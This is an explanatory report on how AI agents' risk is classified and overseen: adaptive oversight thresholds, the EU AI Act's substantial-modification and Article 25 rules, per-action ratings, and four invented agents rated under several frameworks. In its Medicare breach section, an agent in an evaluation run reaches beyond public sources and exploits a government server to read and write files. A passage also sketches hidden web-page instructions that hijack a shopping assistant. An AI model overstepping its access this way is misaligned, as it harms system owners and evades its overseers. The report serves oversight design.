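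An update to another system can change an agent's risk. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the hypothetical example of a hospital with several linked AI systems. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients afterwards and uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm. The first system's provider recalibrates it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system is unchanged, but it now receives estimates unlike those its provider tested it on and may perform worse.

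### Engin and Hand's three dimensions

Engin and Hand (2025) argue in *Toward Adaptive Categories* that fixed categories are not enough on their own for systems whose role, behaviour or oversight can change. The same model can summarise an article and then support a clinical decision. New data can gradually alter a system's behaviour without crossing any boundary that would trigger a review. In a group of agents, authority depends on how they interact, so assigning a risk level to each agent separately misses part of the risk. People may also keep formal oversight after losing any real influence.

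Engin and Hand propose tracking changes in three dimensions. Decision authority is who makes the decisions, process autonomy is how far the system runs without human intervention, and accountability is how people and organisations share responsibility for the results. Switching off the assistant's approvals changes all three. The assistant now decides on refunds and issues them without pausing, and it is less clear whether the team leader, the administrator or the provider should answer for a wrong refund.

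Their example is an AI system for dispatching emergency services. At first, human dispatchers make most decisions and accountability is clear. As the city expands it, the system does more in real time, and responsibility spreads across dispatchers, developers and city managers.

Engin and Hand also name points at which oversight should change:

| Threshold | What has changed | What oversight needs |
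|---|---|---|
| Verification to delegation | People can no longer check every output | Statistical audits and better handling of exceptions |
| Process to outcome | Seeing how the system works is no longer enough | Checks on results |
| Information to authority | The system decides instead of advising | Stronger override powers and formal accountability |
| Individual to collective | Behaviour emerges from a group of systems | Monitoring of the whole network |

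A system can pass the third threshold without anyone changing a setting. If doctors almost never override a diagnostic system that officially only advises them, the system is in effect making the decisions. Engin and Hand suggest that hospitals regularly measure how often doctors override such systems.

The rate at which doctors override the system is useful but ambiguous. If they override 2% of its recommendations, the system may be wrong 2% of the time, with doctors catching every mistake, or it may be wrong 10% of the time, with doctors missing at least four mistakes out of five. To find out which, the hospital would have to ask other doctors to judge a sample of patients without seeing the recommendations.

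### The case for stable thresholds

Duties, budgets and penalties all depend on stable thresholds. A company that must pay for an outside audit has to know this when it sets its budget, and a court can't fairly fine a company for crossing a threshold that changed last week.

This objection doesn't apply to tracking itself, because an agent can drift across a fixed threshold, just as a driver can speed up past a fixed speed limit. But Engin and Hand also want the thresholds to move as technology develops, which could put an unchanged agent into a higher risk level.

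Engin and Hand compare governance to a statistical model, which misses real patterns if it is too rigid and reacts to noise if it is too flexible. Thresholds should therefore change deliberately, in response to substantial changes in what AI can do. Engin and Hand would keep legal categories as "regulatory anchors". The EU AI Act's risk levels could set the minimum requirements, and tracking would adjust the intensity of oversight within each level.

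This would give companies a stable minimum, but it wouldn't help when an agent's legal level is wrong. The refund assistant could stay outside the high-risk category after all three changes, even if the company tracked it carefully.

The precedents Engin and Hand cite are also mixed. Lenders regularly adjust the credit score they require, raising it when the economy weakens. But a lender does this for its own business, whereas a regulator that moves a threshold imposes costs on others. They also cite autism, where changes to the diagnostic thresholds in 1987 and 1994 directly affected diagnosis rates. If a regulator moved its thresholds in the same way, the number of agents classified as high-risk could rise even if no agent had become more dangerous.

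Engin and Hand acknowledge that nobody has a standard way to measure a system's position on the three dimensions. Until one exists, their proposal suits a company's internal monitoring better than a law that imposes fines. A company can limit the instability by raising an agent's level as soon as it crosses a threshold but lowering it only at an annual review.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

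The European Commission says in its FAQ that changes to an AI system have, in principle, no legal implications under EU law, and this holds for most agents. The main exception is high-risk systems, for which a "substantial modification" can require a new conformity assessment.

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a change as substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. A change of operating system or software architecture, for example, may affect compliance, according to the Commission's *Recital 128* page. A substantially changed system counts as a new one.

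Providers of hiring systems, and of systems in every other Annex III area except biometrics, carry out the new assessment themselves, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. Schnurr adds that under general EU product guidance, a provider need not repeat tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect.

Schnurr's main example is a retailer that buys a high-risk system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer reconfigures it to assess existing employees for promotion, gives it their performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Unless the initial assessment anticipated these changes, they are likely to be a substantial modification. Other changes are harder to classify:

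| Change to the hiring system | Why it might matter |
|---|---|
| The retailer uses it for all job roles | It affects more people, and the provider assessed it only for entry-level jobs |
| The retailer retrains it on the last 12 months of applications | Its accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
| The retailer adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off | Its risks may shift although its code and training data stay the same |
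| The vendor replaces the underlying model | Its accuracy may change significantly |

If a system continues to learn after its launch, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial. A provider can therefore reduce later work by defining the initial assessment broadly. This is reasonable if the provider tests the planned range of changes, but a vague plan could allow almost any change to count as planned.

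Turning off human approval doesn't change a hiring agent's risk level, because approval never lowered it. But the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and Schnurr lists changes to oversight among the changes that may affect compliance. If the provider assessed the agent only with approvals on, turning them off could be a substantial modification.

Schnurr wants routine updates to stay outside the rule, so that companies don't avoid improving their systems. CERRE's members, including Apple and Microsoft, supported the paper's series and would benefit from this reading, although CERRE describes its research as independent. Schnurr also recognises the danger that small updates could add up to a large change. Ten updates that each make a ranking 2% less accurate for older applicants would together make it about 18% less accurate, even if no single update seemed substantial. The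 paper suggests that the Commission consider periodic checks on the combined effect of small updates.

The Act also gives companies a reason not to update old systems. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, high-risk systems already on the market before a cut-off date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company could therefore keep an outdated hiring agent to avoid the duties that would apply if it significantly redesigned the agent.

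### A general-purpose agent for job applications

Suppose a company connects a general-purpose agent to its recruitment inbox to produce a ranked shortlist of applicants. The agent's provider has clearly excluded high-risk uses in all its materials, so the agent was not high-risk before the company connected it. The rule on substantial modification doesn't apply, because it covers only systems that are already high-risk.

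Article 25 does apply. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, makes a deployer the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

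The company has done the last of these, so it takes on the provider's duties for the hiring agent. The original provider is no longer the legal provider of that system but must normally help the company comply. Since the 2026 amendment, this help has expressly included technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing.

The original provider owes none of this help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its agent into a high-risk system. The company may therefore have all of a provider's duties without a right to the documents it needs to fulfil them. Another paragraph of Article 25 requires component suppliers to agree in writing on the help they will give, and offers no such opt-out. Schnurr finds it unclear whether that paragraph would still oblige the original provider to help.

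The result is different if the provider advertised the agent for every business task, because the Commission's draft guidelines would already treat it as high-risk. The company would then remain a deployer, with that role's lighter duties, unless it substantially modified the agent.

Many companies will never make such a deliberate decision. In one of Schnurr's examples, a company licenses a general assistant for all its staff. HR employees still rank candidates themselves, but they have the assistant summarise CVs, and some use it to compare candidates' skills and degrees systematically. It is unclear whether this use changes the assistant's purpose. A strict reading would turn many ordinary employers into providers, while a lenient one would let a company obtain AI rankings through its employees' habits without taking responsibility for them. One sensible test would be whether the output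 materially influences who gets an interview, which is already the test for the Article 6(3) exemption.

Schnurr considers Article 25 poorly suited to an agent that starts sorting job applications on its own, for example while clearing an inbox, because nobody has deliberately changed its purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Meanwhile, a company can avoid the problem by denying its general-purpose agents access to job applications.

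### Rating each action as it arises

Rating each action when the agent is about to take it would avoid much of this reclassification. The phone agent in *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents*, whose calls each get their own level from 0 to 3, works this way. The table adds an invented example for each level:

| Level | Response | Possible call |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Accept the risk and let the agent call | The user asks it to call a sister |
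| 1 | Reduce the risk by checking past calls | The user asks for "Chen", and there are three in the contacts |
| 2 | Transfer the risk by choosing a service with enough insurance | The agent must discuss a bank account |
| 3 | Avoid the risk by not calling | An email from a stranger asks it to read out a security code |

Rating each action is much more precise than giving the whole agent one level. A "high" rating for the whole agent might require approval for the call to the sister, while a "low" one might let the agent read out the security code. Ratings by action can also be updated when the agent gets a new tool or contact, rather than at the next annual review.

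The paper gives no rule for turning its indicators, such as privacy or auditability, into a level. The level 2 response requires the user to choose an insured service in advance, so it comes too late if the agent discovers the risk only when it is about to call. Insurance may pay for a loss, but it can't undo the disclosure of an account number.

Assigning responsibility is also a problem. If the agent mishears a command and calls the wrong person, the paper assigns most of the responsibility to the agent and a smaller share to the user who failed to notice. The company that made the agent may also be liable if an obvious flaw in its software caused serious harm. But the agent has no money to pay compensation, so a court would have to assign its share to the user or the company.

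The main drawback of rating each action is that the agent becomes less predictable. A user can't be sure in advance that the agent will make an important call, and a company can't easily budget for the number of actions that will need approval. A regulator can inspect a system's risk level before launch, but ratings for individual actions don't exist until the agent is working.

Even an accurate rating system can produce many false alarms. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 100 are dangerous. If the rating system flags 95% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, it misses five dangerous actions and produces 293 warnings, of which 198 are false. Employees who see about two false alarms for every real one may start to approve everything.

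Harm can also build up over several actions that each seem safe. An agent might split a €10,000 payment into 20 payments of €500, or copy a customer list into a report and later email the report to an outsider. To catch this, the system has to rate each action in light of the earlier ones.

A company can rate both the agent as a whole and each of its actions. It can base the agent's overall risk level on the worst thing its permissions allow, and use that stable level for budgets, audits and legal duties. The action ratings can determine which requests an employee sees, and a record of them helps the company decide when to reassess the agent. If the share of calls rated level 2 or above rises from 1% to 5% in three months, the agent's work has probably changed, even if nobody has added a tool or altered a setting.

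## The same agents rated under different frameworks

The same agent can be low risk under one framework and high risk under another. This section uses four invented agents to show how much the ratings can differ and which factor causes the difference. The descriptions are detailed because a single permission or line of advertising can change an agent's risk level.

### Four agents

The personal assistant is a consumer product that works in its owner's browser, with access to the owner's email and accounts at several shops. It sends emails and makes purchases of up to €200 on its own, but asks before spending more. It remembers past orders and conversations indefinitely. The provider advertises it for errands, travel and correspondence, and clearly excludes the uses on the EU's high-risk list in all its materials.

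A large retailer uses the ranking agent. It reads the CVs in the company's recruitment system, scores each one against the job description and gives a recruiter a ranked list with reasons. It can't contact or reject anyone, and it keeps no memory between vacancies.

The coding agent maintains a cinema chain's website. It edits the code, runs tests and releases new versions, and it can change the live bookings database. A programmer sets its tasks but only has to approve deletions from the database.

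The hospital booking agent talks to patients on the hospital's website, where it books, moves and cancels appointments. Patients can also describe their symptoms, and the agent asks follow-up questions, explains possible causes and suggests how soon to see a doctor. The patient confirms each booking, and hospital staff read a sample of the conversations a week later.

### The ratings

A dagger (†) in the table marks a result that required judgement because the framework's terms are general or the agent falls between its categories. The other results follow from the framework's text.

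| Agent | EU AI Act | China's Implementation Opinions | Singapore's Model Framework | TrustX ARC | User role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal assistant | Limited† | Lighter rules† | No level | High | Approver (level 4) |
| Ranking agent | High | Unclear† | No level | Medium or high† | Operator (level 1)† |
| Coding agent | Minimal† | Lighter rules† | No level | High | Approver (level 4) |
| Hospital booking agent | High† | Stricter rules† | No level | High | Patient: consultant (level 3)†; staff: observer (level 5)† |

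The ranking agent's EU risk level is the easiest to establish, because evaluating job candidates is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The hospital agent helps to diagnose patients, and software that does this can count as a medical device. If it does, and an outside body has to assess it, the agent is high-risk under the Act's product-safety route. The personal assistant is not high-risk by either route, but transparency rules apply to it because it writes to people.

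All four ratings under the Chinese Opinions are judgements, because the Opinions name only daily entertainment and office work as examples of lower-risk fields. In the translation by Geopolitechs, point 22 promotes agents for online shopping and bill payment alongside office work, which suggests lighter rules for the personal assistant. Point 16 encourages software engineering agents for work from requirements analysis to testing, but the cinema's agent also releases the code.

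The Opinions are more cautious about medicine. Point 26 calls for developing pre-diagnosis consultation agents "gradually", and the Opinions support mandatory standards in health care, among other fields. Point 27, on human resources, covers skills training, employment services and labour disputes but doesn't mention ranking applicants. A regulator could treat the ranking agent either as office software or as a sensitive system that affects people's livelihoods.

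Singapore's framework lists factors for judging risk but doesn't define risk levels, so each company has to set its own. The examples of harm in IMDA's first version fit three of the four agents. They include wrong medical appointments that affect a patient's health, biased hiring decisions and the deletion of a live codebase. The framework doesn't rank these harms. The legal news site Mondaq lists a domain's tolerance for error as one of the factors. On that factor, the hospital agent would rank as riskier than the cinema's, because a double-booked seat is easier to put right than a missed diagnosis.

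Under TrustX ARC, a single score of 3 makes an agent high-risk. The personal assistant gets a 3 for reaching other companies' websites, and the hospital agent gets one for dealing with the public. Under the framework's extension, a coding assistant should get a high level whenever it can reach live systems.

The user roles are levels of autonomy rather than risk, and an agent's level depends on which version of the scale the assessor uses. IMDA's adaptation has only four kinds of human involvement, with no equivalent of the consultant. It classes an agent that needs approval before any payment as collaboration, but puts one that needs approval only above a set amount in a different category. If the personal assistant's provider lowered the €200 limit to zero, the assistant's IMDA category would change, but its owner would probably still be an approver on the five-role scale.

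### Why the levels differ

The coding agent's ratings differ the most, from minimal under the EU AI Act to high under TrustX ARC, because of its functions. The Act bases its level on what the agent is for, and selling cinema tickets isn't a listed use. Under TrustX ARC, the level depends on what the agent can reach, and a bad command could delete every booking for the weekend.

Changing one fact at a time shows that the two frameworks' levels depend on different facts. If a power company used the same agent on software that keeps the grid safe, the EU level could rise to high, while the TrustX ARC level would stay the same. If the cinema chain instead confined the agent to a sandbox and had a programmer release the code, the TrustX ARC level could fall to medium, but the EU level would still be minimal.

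The ranking agent is high-risk under the Act because of its use, but it has the lowest autonomy level of the four agents because its user, the recruiter, makes every decision. If 200 people apply and the recruiter reads only the top 20 CVs, the agent has effectively rejected the other 180 by itself. The five roles don't account for this because they describe the agent's user, and the applicants aren't users.

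The recruiter could regain some control by reading 20 of the other 180 CVs at random. If 18 of the 180 applicants deserved an interview, the recruiter would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one of them and discovering that the ranking was unreliable. But a recruiter with automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output, won't check. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that Singapore's May update added practices and case studies on this bias. The EU rating fits this agent better than the autonomy level does.

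The personal assistant's low EU level depends partly on how its provider advertises it. If the provider promised that it could handle any task, it would be high-risk by default under the draft guidelines, but its TrustX ARC level wouldn't change.

TrustX ARC puts a shopping assistant on the same high level as a hospital agent that advises patients. This is defensible because the assistant has access to its owner's email, which the €200 limit on each unapproved purchase doesn't protect. An attacker who hid instructions in a web page could have the assistant request password resets for the owner's other accounts, open the emails and pass on the links. However, the framework has only three levels, so the rating doesn't reflect that the hospital agent's mistakes could kill someone.

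The three frameworks that give risk levels all rate the hospital agent strictly, but for different reasons. The reason is its advice on symptoms under the Act, probably its sector under China's Opinions, and its contact with the public and use of clinical data under TrustX ARC. If the hospital removed the advice and kept the bookings, the EU level would probably drop to limited, while the TrustX ARC level would stay high. The three strict ratings are therefore not independent confirmations of the same danger, though a hospital might read them that way.

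### The Medicare portal breach

A real incident can show which factors would have given advance warning. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

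The agent's task was to research medical spending. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described it as internet research for OpenAI's research team. OpenAI wrote in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that the unauthorised access happened "during internal training and evaluation". The two descriptions are compatible if the research was an exercise for training or testing a model. Neither suggests that anyone told the agent to break into a website.

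The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, and failed. It then found that the Medicare portal's server would carry out instructions that anyone could send through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, listed files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI told the Australian government that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records or deleted data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

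Rating the task by deployment sector would have given an assessor little warning. Compiling figures on public spending is not a sensitive use, and Albanese said that the portal held non-sensitive information. The EU AI Act generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a system goes on the market, and a commercial agent for the same task wouldn't be on the Act's high-risk list. An assessor might have noticed the word "medical" and rated the task as health care. That warning would have been warranted, but it would have been based on a danger to patients when the actual danger was to a server.

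Considering breadth of impact would have helped only if the assessor had counted tasks rather than users, because the agent had no customers and its user count would have been close to zero. OpenAI found the breach in a review that, according to Information Age, spanned "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If only one run in 100 million ended in a break-in, a billion runs would produce about ten. At this scale, a developer has to plan for behaviour that a test of 10,000 runs would almost certainly miss.

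The functions factor would have shown the risk more clearly, but only to an assessor who looked beyond the agent's permissions. A research agent is supposed to only read web pages, but a page request to a badly protected server can contain a command. This agent used such a request to write a file to a computer where it had no write permission. The distinction between reading and writing works well for a company's own database but is unreliable on the open web, where it depends on the security of other people's servers.

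The agent's access to the open web would also have counted as a risk under IMDA's factors, and reaching third-party systems would have been enough to make it high-risk under TrustX ARC.

Supervision was probably the other weak point. OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, and emailed the Australian agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September. The delay suggests that nobody was watching this run in a way that could have stopped it, which would make the human an observer at most. Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security, told Coker that if a leading AI company can't see such behaviour as it happens, other organisations should assume they can't either unless they monitor their agents while those agents are running.

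These warnings are easy to overrate in hindsight. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, of which 700 can use the open web, and five of those 700 would try to break into a website. A rule that rates every agent with web access as high-risk flags all five, along with 695 others. About 0.7% of the flagged agents are dangerous, compared with 0.5% of all the company's agents. TrustX ARC would have put the research agent at the right level, but the company would have learned almost nothing about which of its 700 high-risk agents to worry about.

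A list of approved websites might not have helped either. A researcher would send an agent to the Medicare statistics portal to look up medical spending, so a sensible list would have included it. It would have been better to limit the kinds of requests the agent could send, for example by letting it open pages and fill in forms but not write its own commands.

The most specific warning came during the task, when the agent tried to get non-public data from the statistics institute, showing that it would go beyond public sources to finish its research. A system that rated each action could have stopped it at that point, before it reached the Medicare portal. None of the ratings in the table above would have done this by themselves, because an assessor sets them before the agent starts work.

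### Whether assessors agree

If two assessors regularly give the same agent different risk levels under the same framework, its level depends partly on who rates it. An early sign of this came in 2023, when appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes business use of AI, classified 106 AI systems under the draft EU AI Act. It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not. The remaining 40% were unclear, so the share of high-risk systems could have been between 18% and 58%.

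Those figures are now mainly of historical interest because the study covered ordinary business software that predates current agents, and lawmakers later added the Article 6(3) exemption to the Act. The study also measured how often the draft law gave a clear answer, rather than how often people agreed. Two lawyers may both find a case unclear, or they may each be certain of opposite results.

There is less evidence for agents. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* paper acknowledges that scoring is subjective but reports no test of how often assessors disagree.

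The ranking agent shows how such a disagreement could arise. Three of its twelve scores are open to argument:

- CVs are "regulated" data (a score of 3) if that includes anything covered by data protection law, but only "confidential" (2) if it means medical or financial records.
- The agent's effects are public (3) if the assessor counts applicants, but limited to one department (2) if the assessor counts recruiters.
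- Ranking people may involve drawing inferences about them (3) or merely combining a limited amount of data (2).

An assessor who chooses the lower score all three times rates the agent medium-risk, but a single 3 makes it high-risk. Two assessors could therefore agree on eleven of the twelve scores and still give the agent different risk levels.

This sensitivity comes from taking the highest score. Suppose an agent should score no higher than 2 on any of the 12 dimensions, but an assessor has an independent 5% chance of mistakenly giving a 3 on each. The chance of at least one mistaken 3 is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. Two such assessors would agree about 90% of the time on whether a given dimension deserves a 3, but would disagree on the final level about half the time. An average is much steadier, because scoring one dimension 3 instead of 2 raises it by only 0.08. Using the highest score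 therefore makes TrustX ARC more cautious but somewhat less reliable.

Software could make ratings more consistent. *ARCvisor* (Foo, Khoo and Lee, 2025) presents a web tool for applying the GovTech capability framework. A user links to an agent's code or fills in a form, and a language model writes a description of the system and suggests which capabilities it has. The tool then looks up the matching risks in the register, and a second model scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact and explains the scores. The user can correct the results at every stage.

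In a small pilot, GovTech's own governance and engineering staff gave the tool an average of 4.8 out of 5 for usability and 4.4 for accuracy. All agreed that it more than halved assessment time. One participant reported that the tool had missed a capability, which matters because it uses the list of capabilities to find risks.

The pilot's survey had questions about usability, accuracy, coverage and time. It didn't measure consistency, though Foo and colleagues say the pilot demonstrated consistency as well as usability and time savings. The accuracy score is participants' opinion of suggestions they had already seen, so it may partly reflect automation bias. If two assessors both accept a model's suggested likelihood score of 4, they agree perfectly, even if the correct score is 2.

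A fair test would have several assessors rate the same agents separately, before seeing any suggestions. It would also have to allow for agreement by chance, which is high when most agents get the same level. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, does this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two assessors each rate 90% of agents high risk and 10% medium. They would agree 82% of the time even if they assigned the levels at random in those proportions. If they actually agree on 85% of agents, kappa is only about 0.17, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A framework that rates nearly everything high could therefore report a high rate of agreement without helping its users tell agents apart.

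### Whether high ratings predict incidents

Assessors can agree on a risk level that is wrong, so testing a level requires comparing it with what the agent later does. Neither the TrustX ARC paper nor the ARCvisor pilot makes this comparison, and Foo and colleagues have not yet checked the register's risks and controls against evidence, which they leave to future work. The Medicare breach is a single case, chosen because something went wrong, so it can't show how many agents with the same features never cause trouble.

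The comparison is also hard because a rating changes how people treat the agent. Suppose a company has 100 agents that it rates high-risk and 100 that it rates low-risk. Without safeguards, the first group would cause 20 incidents a year and the second group four. The company gives the high-risk agents safeguards that prevent 90% of their incidents, so those agents cause two. Its records now show twice as many incidents among the low-risk agents, although every rating was correct. Someone who judged the framework by these records might drop both the framework and the safeguards.

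One way around this is to count agents' attempts as well as the harm they do. If the safeguards in this example work by blocking actions, the company would log 20 attempts in the high-risk group (two successful and 18 blocked) and four in the low-risk group, as the ratings would predict. The company would have to monitor both groups equally closely, or it would miss attempts by the agents it had rated low. It would also need to record each agent's risk level on the day of the attempt, since a later review may change it. In the Medicare case, the agent's failed attempt on the statistics institute would have counted.
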